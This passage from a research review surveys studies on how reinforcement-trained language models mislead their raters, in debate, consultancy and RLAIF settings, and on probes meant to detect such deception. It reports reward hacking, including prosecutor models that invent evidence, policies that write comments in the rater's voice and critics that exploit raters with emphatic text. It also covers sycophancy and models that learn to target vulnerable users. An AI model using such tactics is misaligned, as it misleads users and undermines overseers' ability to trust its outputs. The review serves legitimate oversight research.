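In tests with small models from 2023 and 2024, the solver answered 57.0% of problems correctly and the faithful translator 56.9%, while accuracy in the original kind of game was only 22.3% with the same models. Kim and Lee caution that their prover in the original game could not reason before writing its proof, which may account for much of the gap. As in the earlier study, the model in the sneaky role took longer to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first. The experiment had only two rounds and no human judges.

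### A prosecutor that invents evidence

A rater can check the solution to a grade-school mathematics problem using only the facts in the problem, but a rater who depends on the arguer for the facts is easier to mislead. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) used reinforcement learning to make a model with only 3 billion parameters much better at changing another model's stance. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (October 2026) examined how this kind of training affects a model's honesty.

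One study used records of criminal trials held at the Old Bailey in London between 1674 and 1913. The model being trained plays the prosecutor and has a list of the evidence. A larger model, Qwen3.5-35B, plays the juror and knows the charge but not the evidence. The prosecutor makes three arguments, and after each one the juror gives the probability that the defendant is guilty. The reward is the juror's final probability minus its starting one, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. The reward does not depend on whether the defendant was guilty, so the study measures bad arguments rather than wrong verdicts.

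A neutral juror started out 50% sure of guilt and a sceptical one 10% sure. Before training, a prosecutor model with 4 billion parameters raised the sceptical juror's probability of guilt by 49 percentage points on average. After 100 training steps, it raised it by 86 points, to about 96%. For a prosecutor with 8 billion parameters, the average increase grew from 37 to 86 points. The number of invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six.

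In a case about a sailor's stolen bag, the model trained as prosecutor cited a handwritten note and "a public-house surveillance video". Neither was in the evidence, and the video could not have existed, since the court records end in 1913. This was unintended sophistry, because the model had been instructed in its prompt to be honest about what it presented.

The juror was easy to convince, however. It was told that the prosecutor might leave out evidence but that whatever the prosecutor did reveal "is always true". A juror that accepts this should be persuaded by a surveillance video. The sceptical juror was also told to demand specific, well-supported proof. When the records contained none, the prosecutor could supply it only by making it up. This may be why, by the end of training, nearly every trial with the sceptical juror contained invented evidence, compared with 73% of those with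 the neutral one.

Wei and colleagues used the same model to play the juror and to count the inventions. When counting, it had the list of evidence, so it could identify false claims that it couldn't check as a juror. Human reviewers agreed with 95% of its verdicts on bad tactics in a sample of 30 trials. None of those trials came from a model trained only to persuade, so nobody checked the verdicts where inventions were most common.

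The 8-billion-parameter model also invented more claims in situations outside its training. When it had to persuade a buyer to view a house, or a patient to change their diet, it made up more than twice as many claims as it had before training.

### Which tactics paid

To see which tactics the reward favoured, Wei and colleagues labelled 8,800 trials for 42 persuasion tactics, 31 of them acceptable and 11 not. A strong case is easy to win with any tactic, which would distort a simple correlation between a tactic and the juror's final belief. They therefore estimated how much the case, and the prompt and model, affected both the juror's belief and the use of each tactic. They subtracted these effects and correlated what was left.

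Three unacceptable tactics were among the most strongly correlated with a high final belief: distorting real evidence, inventing evidence, and telling the juror what to believe, as when the prosecutor declared that the probability of guilt was now over 90%. Their use also grew most during training. However, a tactic could correlate with high belief without causing it, because it tends to appear in arguments that are forceful in other ways.

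Some honest tactics were also rewarded, including logical argument. A sound inference from real evidence is a good reason to change one's mind, and the reward is the same for every change of mind. Wei and colleagues think that training favours whichever rewarded tactics are easiest to discover. Inventing evidence has a clear advantage here, because the real evidence in each case is limited but a model can invent an exhibit to fit any case.

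### Which safeguards helped

Wei and colleagues gave the prosecutors a list of permitted and forbidden tactics, and in some versions also trained them beforehand on trials that GPT-5.4-mini had argued without forbidden tactics. Both measures reduced the use of forbidden tactics at first, but the models soon returned to them when the reward depended only on the juror's belief. Sometimes a model wrote in its reasoning that a tactic was forbidden, then used it in its argument.

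Changing the reward worked better. The researchers subtracted 0.3 for each forbidden tactic that the auditing model found in a trial.

| Safeguard | Measured | Forbidden tactics per trial, 4B / 8B model | Shift in juror's belief, 4B / 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of tactics | Before training | −6.2% / −13.8% | – |
| List and honest examples | Before training | −45.1% / −16.4% | – |
| List and penalty | After 200 steps | −56.7% / −55.3% | +27.3% / +26.0% |
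| List, honest examples and penalty | After 200 steps | −72.1% / −60.5% | +31.0% / +48.5% |

Combining all three worked best but reduced persuasiveness. Without a penalty, training increased the shift in belief by about 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger one.

The penalty was most effective against coercive tactics, such as dictating the juror's conclusion, and less effective against distortion and invention. This may be partly because a trial that contains invented evidence loses 0.3 whether the prosecutor invents one fact or six, so inventions after the first add no penalty. Teaching the models to recognise invented claims barely changed how often they used forbidden tactics.

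### A weaker model as the rater

Unlike the prosecutors, who always had to argue for conviction, most models in training can also win approval by being right. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published by Kenton and colleagues in August 2026, shows how long that remains the easiest way. The researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model takes the place of the human rater. The rater was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that did not change during training. It judged each solution eight times, and the reward was the share of favourable verdicts. The researchers used gold labels only to measure the results.

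The policy's reward and accuracy rose together until accuracy peaked at 72.6% and began to fall, while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to add comments in the voice of the rater, use authoritative language, skip steps and declare problems flawed. In runs with an even weaker rater, the comments included lines like "The judge is convinced". Comments of this kind appeared in about 90% of solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. The rater's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

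Tricks that convince a rater work on almost any problem. When Kenton and colleagues trained a policy on only a fifth of the data, its ability to convince the rater carried over to new problems better than its mathematical skill did. They suggest this is because a rater has much the same weaknesses on every question, whereas a mathematical method helps only with some.

Two simple changes to the rating made the problem worse. When the rater compared two solutions and rewarded the better one, as is usual when collecting preferences, the policy exploited the rater even sooner. Requiring the policy to write its solutions in short numbered steps led to a lower peak and a rapid decline.

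The researchers also tried telling the policy to give wrong answers. It did so at first, and once wrote that it "was supposed to give a wrong answer". As training continued, it ignored the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as before. The sneaky prover kept giving wrong answers because its reward required them, whereas this policy was rewarded for approval alone, which was initially easier to get by being right.

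### Adding a critic

A trained opponent is one way to stop a policy from exploiting its rater. Earlier experiments trained debaters on QuALITY questions and assigned them answers to defend. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports that its debaters made raters significantly more accurate, while those trained in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) had not.

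Kenton and colleagues had the policy solve the problem itself rather than being assigned an answer. A critic, played by the same model with a different prompt, then argues that the solution is wrong. If the policy receives a reward of *r*, the critic receives 1 − *r*. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% for a policy rewarded for true correctness. Adding the critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on true correctness.

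Two percentage points is a small gain. The paper gives a probability of 99.87% that the critic improved the peak, but acknowledges that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. Accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of falling, which is more useful. A developer without gold labels wouldn't know when to stop training, so a policy that gets worse after its peak is a serious problem.

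Some of this stability may come from slower training. The runs with a critic used a quarter of the learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the policy's solutions. But accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through, and the rater's verdicts stayed informative for much longer than without a critic, so slower training probably doesn't explain all of it.

### When the critic exploits the rater

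The critic is rewarded whenever the rater rejects a solution, even a correct one. In early experiments its critiques grew much longer, and it won on almost every problem because the rater favoured longer text. The policy's accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think such training normally ends this way unless something restricts the players. They restored the balance between critic and policy by penalising critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.

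Even with a word limit, the critic used bold type and capital letters and quibbled over the wording of problems, whether its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions or to make the strongest case against them. A word limit can also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

In commentary on their own work, Kenton and colleagues accept that the critic may lie, because developers would discard it after training and keep only the policy. They compare it to a lawyer who argues as hard as possible regardless of the facts. They are less happy with its shouting, which they regard as exploiting the rater.

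The critic became more dishonest when the researchers weakened the rater by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the policy had misread the problem. Allowing the policy to reply kept the rater's verdicts more reliable and brought the policy's accuracy almost back to its level with the normal rater. But the replies also relied on capital letters and accusations, so the improvement did not come from a more honest exchange.

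Persuading this rater of the truth seems to be harder than recognising it. When Kenton and colleagues trained a critic with gold labels, it learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. When they rewarded it for getting the rater to reach the right verdict, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the rater's verdicts were noisy or hard to change.

### Why a similar experiment had a different result

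In *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) also trained a policy and a critic on mathematics, but their rater became less reliable during training. They used the harder questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems, with Qwen3-30B as both policy and critic and the weaker Llama 3.1 8B as the rater. The policy became more accurate than one trained without a critic, though less accurate than one trained on true correctness. When the critic spoke twice, the rater began rejecting more and more correct solutions after about 50 training steps.

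The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong, emotive language. It often began by agreeing that a solution seemed correct, then called it incorrect in its final turn, when the policy could no longer reply. Wells and colleagues call this a back-stab. They blame the rules of the game, which reward the critic for every rejection and let it speak last.

The rater in Kenton and colleagues' study approved wrong answers when there was no critic, whereas the rater in Wells and colleagues' experiment rejected correct ones. Rejecting correct answers is wasteful but does not in itself reward mistakes. It also helps to explain how the policy could improve while the verdicts got worse. Training compared each solution's reward with the average for eight attempts at the same problem. If the rater accepts 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones, it rejects nearly every solution, but correct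 ones still earn more than the average, so training continues to favour them.

Much of the remaining difference probably comes from how much the critic could write. Kenton and colleagues limited it to 150 words, and Wells and colleagues to 768 tokens per turn, which is several times as much. The raters also differed, and when Wells and colleagues used Qwen3-30B as the rater too, the critic's attacks took longer to succeed. Kenton and colleagues offer another reason. Qwen3-30B could already solve most of the MATH problems, and they think this led Wells and colleagues to weaken it by restricting its reasoning. Part of its later improvement may therefore have come from learning to work within the restriction.

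Wells and colleagues treat their results as an illustration. They present one run of each set-up, and they put more work into the prompts for debate than for the version without a critic. The two studies agree on the main point, that a critic trained to win learns to exploit a weak rater unless the rules prevent it.

It is still unclear whether the critic needs training. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, an untrained critic was no better than having no critic. By contrast, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, found that a fixed critic worked about as well as one optimised together with the policy, and that more rounds of debate made raters harder to exploit. But they selected among samples instead of training the models. As Wells and colleagues point out, sampling finds only behaviour that a model already shows fairly often, while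 training can lead to behaviour it would almost never have tried. A fixed critic may therefore be enough when the policy is optimised by sampling, but not when it is trained.

### Which of these arguments mislead people?

The experiments differ in what they reward and who does the rating, and few of them include people.

| Training | What earns the reward | Rater during training | Typical misleading argument | Evidence from people |
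|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Approval | Reward model, or two simple tests | Selective or invented evidence, programs that pass only simple tests | People approved more wrong answers |
| Kirchner and colleagues, sneaky prover | Approval of a wrong answer | Small verifier | One error among correct steps | People caught fewer errors in later rounds of a flawed pilot |
| Kim and Lee, sneaky translator | Approval of a wrong answer | Small verifier | Proof of a wrong answer | None |
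| Wei and colleagues | Change in the juror's belief | Larger model without the evidence | Invented or distorted evidence | None |
| Kenton and colleagues, no critic | Approval | Weaker model | Comments in the rater's voice, skipped steps | None |
| Wells and colleagues, critic | Rejection of a solution | Weaker or equal model | Emotive attacks on correct solutions | None |

Only the training by Wen and colleagues has been shown to produce wrong answers that mislead people more often, and missing inputs complicate their results on the reading task. There is similar but much weaker evidence for the sneaky prover. Khan and colleagues' GPT-4-Turbo consultants also misled people, but they did so because their drafts were selected, not because they were trained to mislead.

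The effects on model raters are a poor guide to the effects on people. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) recorded people's beliefs after each turn of a conversation with GPT-5. About half of the people hardly moved, while the others changed their minds early and then partly returned to their original views. An ordinary language model used in place of a person was too easily convinced by a simplistic persuader, and the choice of stand-in affected which persuaders seemed best. The conversations were about opinions, such as whether social media makes people stupid, so they do not show how often people would approve a wrong answer. The results do suggest that a 0.86 shift in a model juror's belief is weak evidence of how far a human juror's belief would shift.

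People would probably notice some of the learned tricks, such as a solution with the rater's verdict written into it or a surveillance video in a trial from before 1914. They would find it harder to catch a single wrong division in a page of correct arithmetic, or an invented witness if they didn't have the case file.

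## Is this pressure realistic, too strong or too weak?

Consultancy experiments put raters in a worse position than ordinary training usually does, because half the answers are wrong and raters have little means of checking them. But the experiments are also too mild in one respect, because the consultant is usually a model trained to be honest and has not been trained to convince that particular rater. These differences push the error rate in opposite directions, and it is hard to say which effect is larger. So a finding that people believe a dishonest consultant 40% of the time can't be used directly as the error rate for a training run.

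### Three views of forced dishonesty

Michael and colleagues defend forced dishonesty as a worst case of RLHF. If raters can't tell true claims from false ones, training will reward whatever sounds true. Researchers can't know in advance how often a model might exploit this, so they have the consultant do it deliberately. Supervision that protects raters even then will probably also cope with a model that misleads them occasionally and by accident. The even split gives the rater no reason to favour either answer at the start, as in a debate, and supplies enough wrong answers to measure how raters respond to them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept one model's answer, even outside AI training, is in much the same position as a rater in consultancy.

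Consultancy is arguably too harsh a test because it differs from how people normally use models. A model normally picks its own answer, and a capable one is usually right, so a person who trusts it will do well. In consultancy, the same person would be right only half the time. Many real raters can also look up a claim or run a program. Experiments that remove these advantages exaggerate the danger, and they also make debate look better than it should by comparing it with a very poor alternative. Kenton and colleagues accept that this comparison favours debate in their own 2024 results, and call consultancy a weak baseline because the consultant has a 50% chance of being wrong.

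Others worry that the experiments are too mild because current models are poor at lying. In the same study, Kenton and colleagues suggest that training for honesty may hamper a model that has to defend a wrong answer, and they recommend repeating the tests with models that have had no such training. The problem remained as of October 2026. When Carro and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate, they required each copy to keep to a line of reasoning consistent with its side, because they feared that models trained to be truthful would otherwise use ambiguous wording to drift towards a shared position. In 2023, Michael and colleagues similarly thought that GPT-4 might not yet match people at deception. A future model could be far better at it. The prosecutor models of Wei and colleagues became much more persuasive within 100 training steps, although their juror was easy to persuade.

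### How often the answer is wrong

The raters in the earlier example accept 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. If half of all answers are wrong, out of every 100 answers they accept 45 correct ones and 20 wrong ones, so about 31% of the accepted answers are wrong. If only a tenth of the answers are wrong, they accept 81 correct ones and 4 wrong ones, and the share drops below 5%, even though the raters are just as easy to mislead.

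| Share of all answers that are wrong | Share of accepted answers that are wrong, if raters accept 40% of wrong answers | The same, if raters accept 90% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 90% |
| 50% | 31% | 50% |
| 25% | 13% | 25% |
| 10% | 4.7% | 10% |

In the last column, raters accept correct and wrong answers equally often, so the answers they accept are no more accurate than the model's answers overall.

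These figures support the view that consultancy is too harsh, at least for a developer who wants to collect approved answers as training examples. But a low average error rate can hide a group of questions on which the model is nearly always wrong. Suppose the model gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, with 9 of the errors among 900 easy questions and 91 among 100 hard ones. With the same raters, fewer than 5% of all accepted answers are wrong, but 82% of the accepted answers to hard questions are wrong. People most need help with the hard questions, and an even split is not harsh enough for those questions.

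The proportion of wrong answers matters less directly in reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from differences in reward. With these raters, a correct answer receives an average reward of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.4, a difference of 0.5 however common errors are. On a question that the policy never gets right, though, this difference can't influence it, and it can increase its reward only by arguing better. One of consultancy's designers has argued that developers would want to concentrate their raters' attention on the cases where a mostly reliable model goes wrong, which would bring the proportion of wrong answers back towards one half.

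### Letting the model choose its answer

In 2024, Fabien Roger proposed replacing consultancy with open consultancy, and argued that it could work even with a model that is trying to mislead people. In Roger's version, the model chooses an answer, argues for it, and is rewarded according to how convincing the rater finds the argument. Roger sees this as close to ordinary RLHF, because when a question calls for justification, an answer that a reward model scores highly is usually one that convinces it.

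For a given question, let *c* be how often the rater accepts the model's best argument for the correct answer, and *i* how often they accept its best argument for the wrong one. If *c* is greater than *i*, the model gets less reward for defending the wrong answer, so training pushes it towards the correct one, whichever it would otherwise choose. Even a tiny difference is enough in principle. If *c* is 52% and *i* is 48%, a rater is right only 52% of the time when consultants are assigned an answer to defend. But a fully trained model that could choose its answer would always pick the correct one, because the rater accepts it slightly more often.

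Roger argues that open consultancy can sometimes beat debate as well. If arguments for the correct answer are more convincing by a fifth of a standard deviation on average, but the rater's reaction to any particular argument is largely unpredictable, the correct side wins a debate only about 56% of the time. In open consultancy, a model that can't predict the rater's reactions but knows which side does better on average would always choose to argue the correct side. This calculation assumes that reading two arguments together doesn't change how convincing either is, which Roger calls somewhat unrealistic.

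Letting a model choose which side to argue also helps when it has to work out the answer. A consultant assigned to defend a mathematical claim has little incentive to do a long calculation in front of the rater, because the result may contradict its side. If the model can choose, it has a strong incentive to calculate before picking a side.

Akbir Khan, who led the 2024 debate experiments with GPT-4-Turbo, objected that nothing in consultancy makes *c* greater than *i*. A non-expert might accept a plausible proof that the square root of 3 is rational, and on another occasion a plausible proof that it is irrational. In a debate they see both proofs and can accept only one, so they have to compare them, and each side can attack the other's proof. Khan therefore thinks it is a mistake to assume that an argument is equally convincing with or without an opponent.

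Roger and Khan largely agree on the condition but disagree about how often it holds. When it fails, letting the model choose which answer to defend makes matters worse. If *c* is 48% and *i* is 52%, training pushes the model towards the wrong answer every time, whereas a consultant assigned an answer would still defend the correct one in half of its sessions. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, people accepted correct consultants far more often than incorrect ones. This favours Roger's view, but the result is an average over many questions, and the condition has to hold for each question separately.

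### Tests of open consultancy

Kenton and colleagues tested a version of open consultancy in their 2024 study, with language models as raters. They selected the existing consultancies in which the consultant's assigned answer matched the one it gave when asked directly. They didn't train the consultant, Gemini Pro 1.5. It was right on 88% of questions about a text hidden from the rater, 84% of questions without a hidden text, and 71% of questions involving images.

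The raters were about as convinced when the consultant had chosen wrongly as when the choice was correct. This matches the last column of the table, where approval is unrelated to correctness. The researchers warn that training on such verdicts could amplify a model's existing mistakes.

They also tried open debate, in which a second model attacks the answer the first one chose. Raters were then slightly less likely to accept correct answers, but much better at rejecting wrong ones. Open consultancy still gave higher overall accuracy on the questions with a hidden text, because the consultant was so often right and the raters so often agreed with it. Roger had given a 70% chance that open consultancy would beat both ordinary consultancy and debate on QuALITY, but that prediction was about a trained model.

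The results don't show whether *c* is greater than *i*. The consultant probably chose wrong answers mostly on hard questions and correct answers mostly on easier ones, so the study measures *c* and *i* on different sets of questions. On the hard questions, the correct answer might have been even more convincing than the wrong one if the consultant had defended it.

Kenton and colleagues' August 2026 RLAIF experiment comes closer to what Roger had in mind, because the policy chose its own answers and trained on a weaker model's approval. Its accuracy rose at first, as Roger's argument predicts, but it later wrote comments in the rater's voice that won approval for both correct and wrong answers. Once a trick closes the gap between *c* and *i*, the reward no longer favours the truth, and accuracy did fall from then on. So Roger's condition can hold for a question and a rater at first, then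 fail because of what the policy learns during training.

### Debate without forced lying

If debate looks good only because researchers force consultants to lie, its advantage should disappear when researchers stop doing so. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, published in May 2026, tests this with AI raters. One model, the proposer, writes a solution to a programming or logic problem and argues for it. In the debate version, a critic first judges whether the solution is correct, then argues for that verdict. Neither model has to defend a claim it judges false, and the rater can see the whole problem. The models used as proposers failed on 26% to 40% of the problems when they worked alone, so errors were common without researchers planting any.

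Debate beat open consultancy in three of the five pairings of models. It raised raters' macro-F1 scores by 7 to 16 points, mostly because raters stopped approving wrong solutions. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to identifying correct and incorrect solutions, so a rater who approves everything scores badly. In the other two pairings, debate made no difference.

The researchers found that the critic had to be better than the rater at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and that the rater had to check the critic's claims. The small open-weight model gpt-oss-20B had particular trouble with the second requirement. In a review of its correct verdicts, it had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of cases after consultancy but only 16% to 31% after debate, when it tended to summarise each side's arguments instead. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairings, and stronger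 models may have done better for other reasons.

Adding a second independent consultant on the proposer's side did not close the gap between consultancy and debate in the two programming pairings where this was tested. A single short critique, however, achieved nearly all the benefit of a full debate. The advantage of having an opponent therefore does not come only from forced dishonesty, although it is less dependable than the earlier comparisons suggested.

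### A model that believes its wrong answer

An assigned consultant may know that it is defending a falsehood, but a mistaken model in ordinary use usually doesn't. Sincerity could make the mistaken model more convincing, and experiments with assigned sides would then underestimate the danger. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) compared models arguing for and against their own views.

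In one study, four models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, gave their views on 300 questions. Each question was repeated and reworded, and the study kept the 145 on which every model gave consistent answers. The models then debated each other, or acted as consultants, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the rater. All four earned higher Elo ratings when they defended their own view.

However, these were moral dilemmas and contested opinions, such as whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity. They had no gold labels, so the study can't show that a sincerely mistaken model is better at getting a wrong answer approved. The result also has a simpler explanation. The rater chose the same side of a question in 84.5% of simultaneous debates, no matter who was arguing. If it held much the same views as the debaters, each debater would win more often with its own view even if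 its arguments were no better. In fact, when GPT-5 compared individual arguments without knowing who had written them, it preferred the ones that went against the writer's own view, and found them clearer and more relevant.

Kenton and colleagues' 2024 results also seem to suggest that sincere errors are more convincing, since raters did worse when the consultant had chosen the wrong answer it defended. But those questions may have been harder, which could also explain the result. To test this, researchers would need two models to defend the same wrong answer to the same question, one that believes the answer and one that doesn't.

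Carro and colleagues (2025) also show that a model free to choose a side may not choose the one it believes. Before some debates, they told a model that the rater held views opposed to its own and let it pick a side. The models often switched to the side the rater would favour, but rarely switched when they knew nothing about the rater.

### What the training rewards, and who gives the reward

Commercial training usually combines several goals, while a dishonest consultant's only goal is to win. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes reward signals based on whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, follow the company's rules for model behaviour, and are liked by users. If correctness carries enough weight, a model gains less from arguing well for a wrong answer than a consultant does.

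That weight can change, as it did in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI started to withdraw it on April 28, three days after completing the release. The company had added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, among other changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. Its early assessment was that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Sycophancy is the tendency to please people at the expense of accuracy or good advice. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from earlier the same week, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback.

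OpenAI's usual checks before release did not stop the update. Automatic evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction, and later called this the wrong decision. Approval rose, or at least held steady, while the model got worse by OpenAI's own standards. OpenAI did not publish how often users approved of false statements, or how much the new reward contributed, so the episode provides no error rate to compare with those in the experiments.

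The episode also involved a different kind of rater, the ordinary user. Developers give paid raters instructions, can test their work, and usually ask them to consider whether an answer is correct. Users choose whether to rate a reply, and a thumbs-up may mean only that they enjoyed it. In consultancy, the model tries to persuade the rater that its answer is right. A sycophantic model instead adopts the rater's view, as the models in Carro and colleagues' 2025 study did when they knew the rater's opinions. Either approach can win approval for a wrong answer, but only consultancy depends on a good argument.

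*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) studied language models trained mainly for user approval, using reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users in everyday situations. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else.

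This selectiveness would be hard to notice. If a developer read 100 conversations, each with a different randomly chosen user, there would be a 13% chance that none of them involved a vulnerable user. The average rate of misleading answers could also look reassuringly low. Because the users were simulated, we can't learn from the study how many real people would be vulnerable or how a model would find them. But it does show that training on user feedback can put stronger pressure on a few people than would appear in an experiment that averages over carefully chosen raters.

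### What raters can check

Access to the facts seems to protect raters from misleading arguments less than one might expect. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, raters already had some knowledge of the COVID-19 claims, and consultants argued for a randomly assigned side. After consultancy, raters' average accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%, and among people with mainstream views it fell from 63.4% to 55.9%. After debates, the accuracy of people with mainstream views rose from 64.2% to 71.1%.

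*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) loosened several of consultancy's restrictions at once. In the study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they read GPT-4's argument for an answer it had chosen itself. They knew the model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and it was right on 75% of the questions. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI.

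People who had only the model's answer and the web were right 74% of the time, no better than the model alone. A second group that also received suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up did no better. Ten people who did the research without seeing the model's answer did about as well, at 73%.

People were more confident in the model's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and favour information that supports what one already believes. A web page that confirmed one detail of the model's argument may have made people surer of its conclusion. The effect persisted in the second wave of participants, who were offered a $15 bonus for each correct answer. The research did help somewhat, since people moved less towards the model's wrong answers than towards its right ones. Some of their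 trust was also reasonable, because the model was usually right.

These findings weaken the claim that consultancy is unrealistically harsh. Raters in consultancy have good reason to be suspicious, but people come to trust a model that is right 75% of the time, even when it is wrong. Raters can therefore accept a larger share of a model's wrong answers when it gives fewer of them. The table omits this effect because it holds acceptance rates fixed.

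An earlier experiment in the same paper is somewhat encouraging. In it, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, which got exactly three of them right when asked directly. People who only talked to the model were right 69% of the time, worse than the 75% they would have achieved by always accepting its direct answer. Those who first read the model's arguments for both answers did better on the questions it got wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, but it matches what Kenton and colleagues found with AI raters in open debate.

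Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people helped by a model did better than the model alone. On general-knowledge questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Participants may simply have trusted their own knowledge where they had it and the model's where they didn't. This strategy is sensible, but it doesn't require being able to spot the model's errors, and it will help less as models come to know everything their raters know.

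### Planted and natural errors

Researchers often plant errors so that they know exactly what a rater should find. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) compared bugs that people had inserted into ChatGPT's programs with bugs that ChatGPT had made itself. The inserted bugs were harder for people to spot and more severe on average. This suggests that planted errors make a test too hard, but the researchers had selected both sets of bugs in ways that favour this result.

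The people who inserted bugs also had to check that an AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts, which made the inserted bugs subtler. The natural bugs came from programs that a rater had scored low while pointing out a clear problem. This selection left out natural bugs that had fooled the raters, so the comparison doesn't show how hard a typical natural bug is to find.

*Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (2024) found that bugs in model-written programs generally differ from those that people make. Surveyed programmers said that most were easy to diagnose and fix, though this took manual effort. They had more difficulty with misunderstandings of the task and missing corner cases (unusual inputs that the program fails to handle). A program with a missing corner case can pass every simple test, as many of the wrong programs did after RLHF in Wen and colleagues'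 experiment.

In question answering, Kenton and colleagues' raters found assigned wrong answers easier to reject than chosen ones, which is the reverse of the pattern for inserted bugs. How researchers select the errors probably matters more than whether they plant them, so an experiment with planted errors can be too hard or too easy.

McAleese and colleagues also provide evidence about errors in real training data. Their contractors came from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT and had a median of five years' Python experience. They could run the programs and consult manuals, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review, which may be longer than they would spend on an ordinary rating. They still caught far fewer of the inserted bugs than AI critics did. The researchers attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to gaps in their specialist knowledge and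 the difficulty of some bugs.

The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked as "flawless". Most of those tasks did not involve programming. The raters missed these errors even though nobody had told ChatGPT to defend a wrong answer.

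## Do detectors that catch planted deception also catch arguments learned through training?

When raters miss errors like these, developers could look inside the model instead of relying on what it writes. A model may hold information that contradicts its own argument, and a detector that could read this information would not depend on how persuasive the argument sounds. Developers could use such a detector to check answers that raters had approved, or to reward the model directly. The detector that Wen and colleagues tried in 2024 caught planted deception but did little better than chance after RLHF. Newer detectors have sometimes caught false answers that a model learned to give through training, but only in simple tasks where the model clearly had the truth available.

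### Probes and AUROC

As a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, at each layer for each token. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these activations without changing the model. They collect examples with known labels, such as true and false statements, record the model's activations on them, and fit a formula that turns the activations into a score. The simplest probes multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results.

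AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores separate two groups. If a high score is meant to indicate a wrong answer, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one. Suppose three wrong answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two right ones score 0.5 and 0.2. The wrong answer scores higher in five of the six pairs of one wrong and one right answer, so AUROC is 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value near 0 means the probe ranks the answers in reverse.

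AUROC does not depend on a cutoff, but anyone using a detector as an alarm has to choose one. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) repeated an earlier lie-detection experiment, and its probe reached an AUROC of 0.963. With the cutoff set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary replies, the probe caught 86.7% of the deceptive ones.

### Wen and colleagues' probing experiment

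MacDiarmid and colleagues built the original detector in 2024 to catch the model that Hubinger and colleagues had fine-tuned to write vulnerable code after a trigger. They needed only two examples, in which a person asks "Are you a helpful AI?" and the reply is "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Subtracting the "yes" activations from the "no" activations gives a direction, and a program's score depends on how far its activations lie along that direction. The detector's AUROC on the fine-tuned model was 0.993.

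Wen and colleagues replaced the subtraction with a small neural network and tried different layers and training settings. They reported the best result, which favours the detector because the best of many attempts will look good partly by luck. The score on their own model was still close to chance. They concluded that a detector that catches planted deception won't necessarily catch sophistry that arises from training.

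The result supports that conclusion, but it doesn't show why the detector failed. A planted backdoor may be easier to detect because the model behaves normally without the trigger and badly with it. A detector could therefore separate good programs from bad ones just by identifying which mode the model is in. RLHF doesn't create a trigger like that, and a model that argues confidently for every answer may be in much the same state whether it is right or wrong.

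### Did the model know it was wrong?

A detector can also fail because the policy has no internal knowledge of the correct answer for a probe to read. Chandna and colleagues estimate that on the reading task, the policy usually saw too little of the story to settle the question. That it may therefore have had no such knowledge is an inference from their critique, and neither team tested it with a probe.

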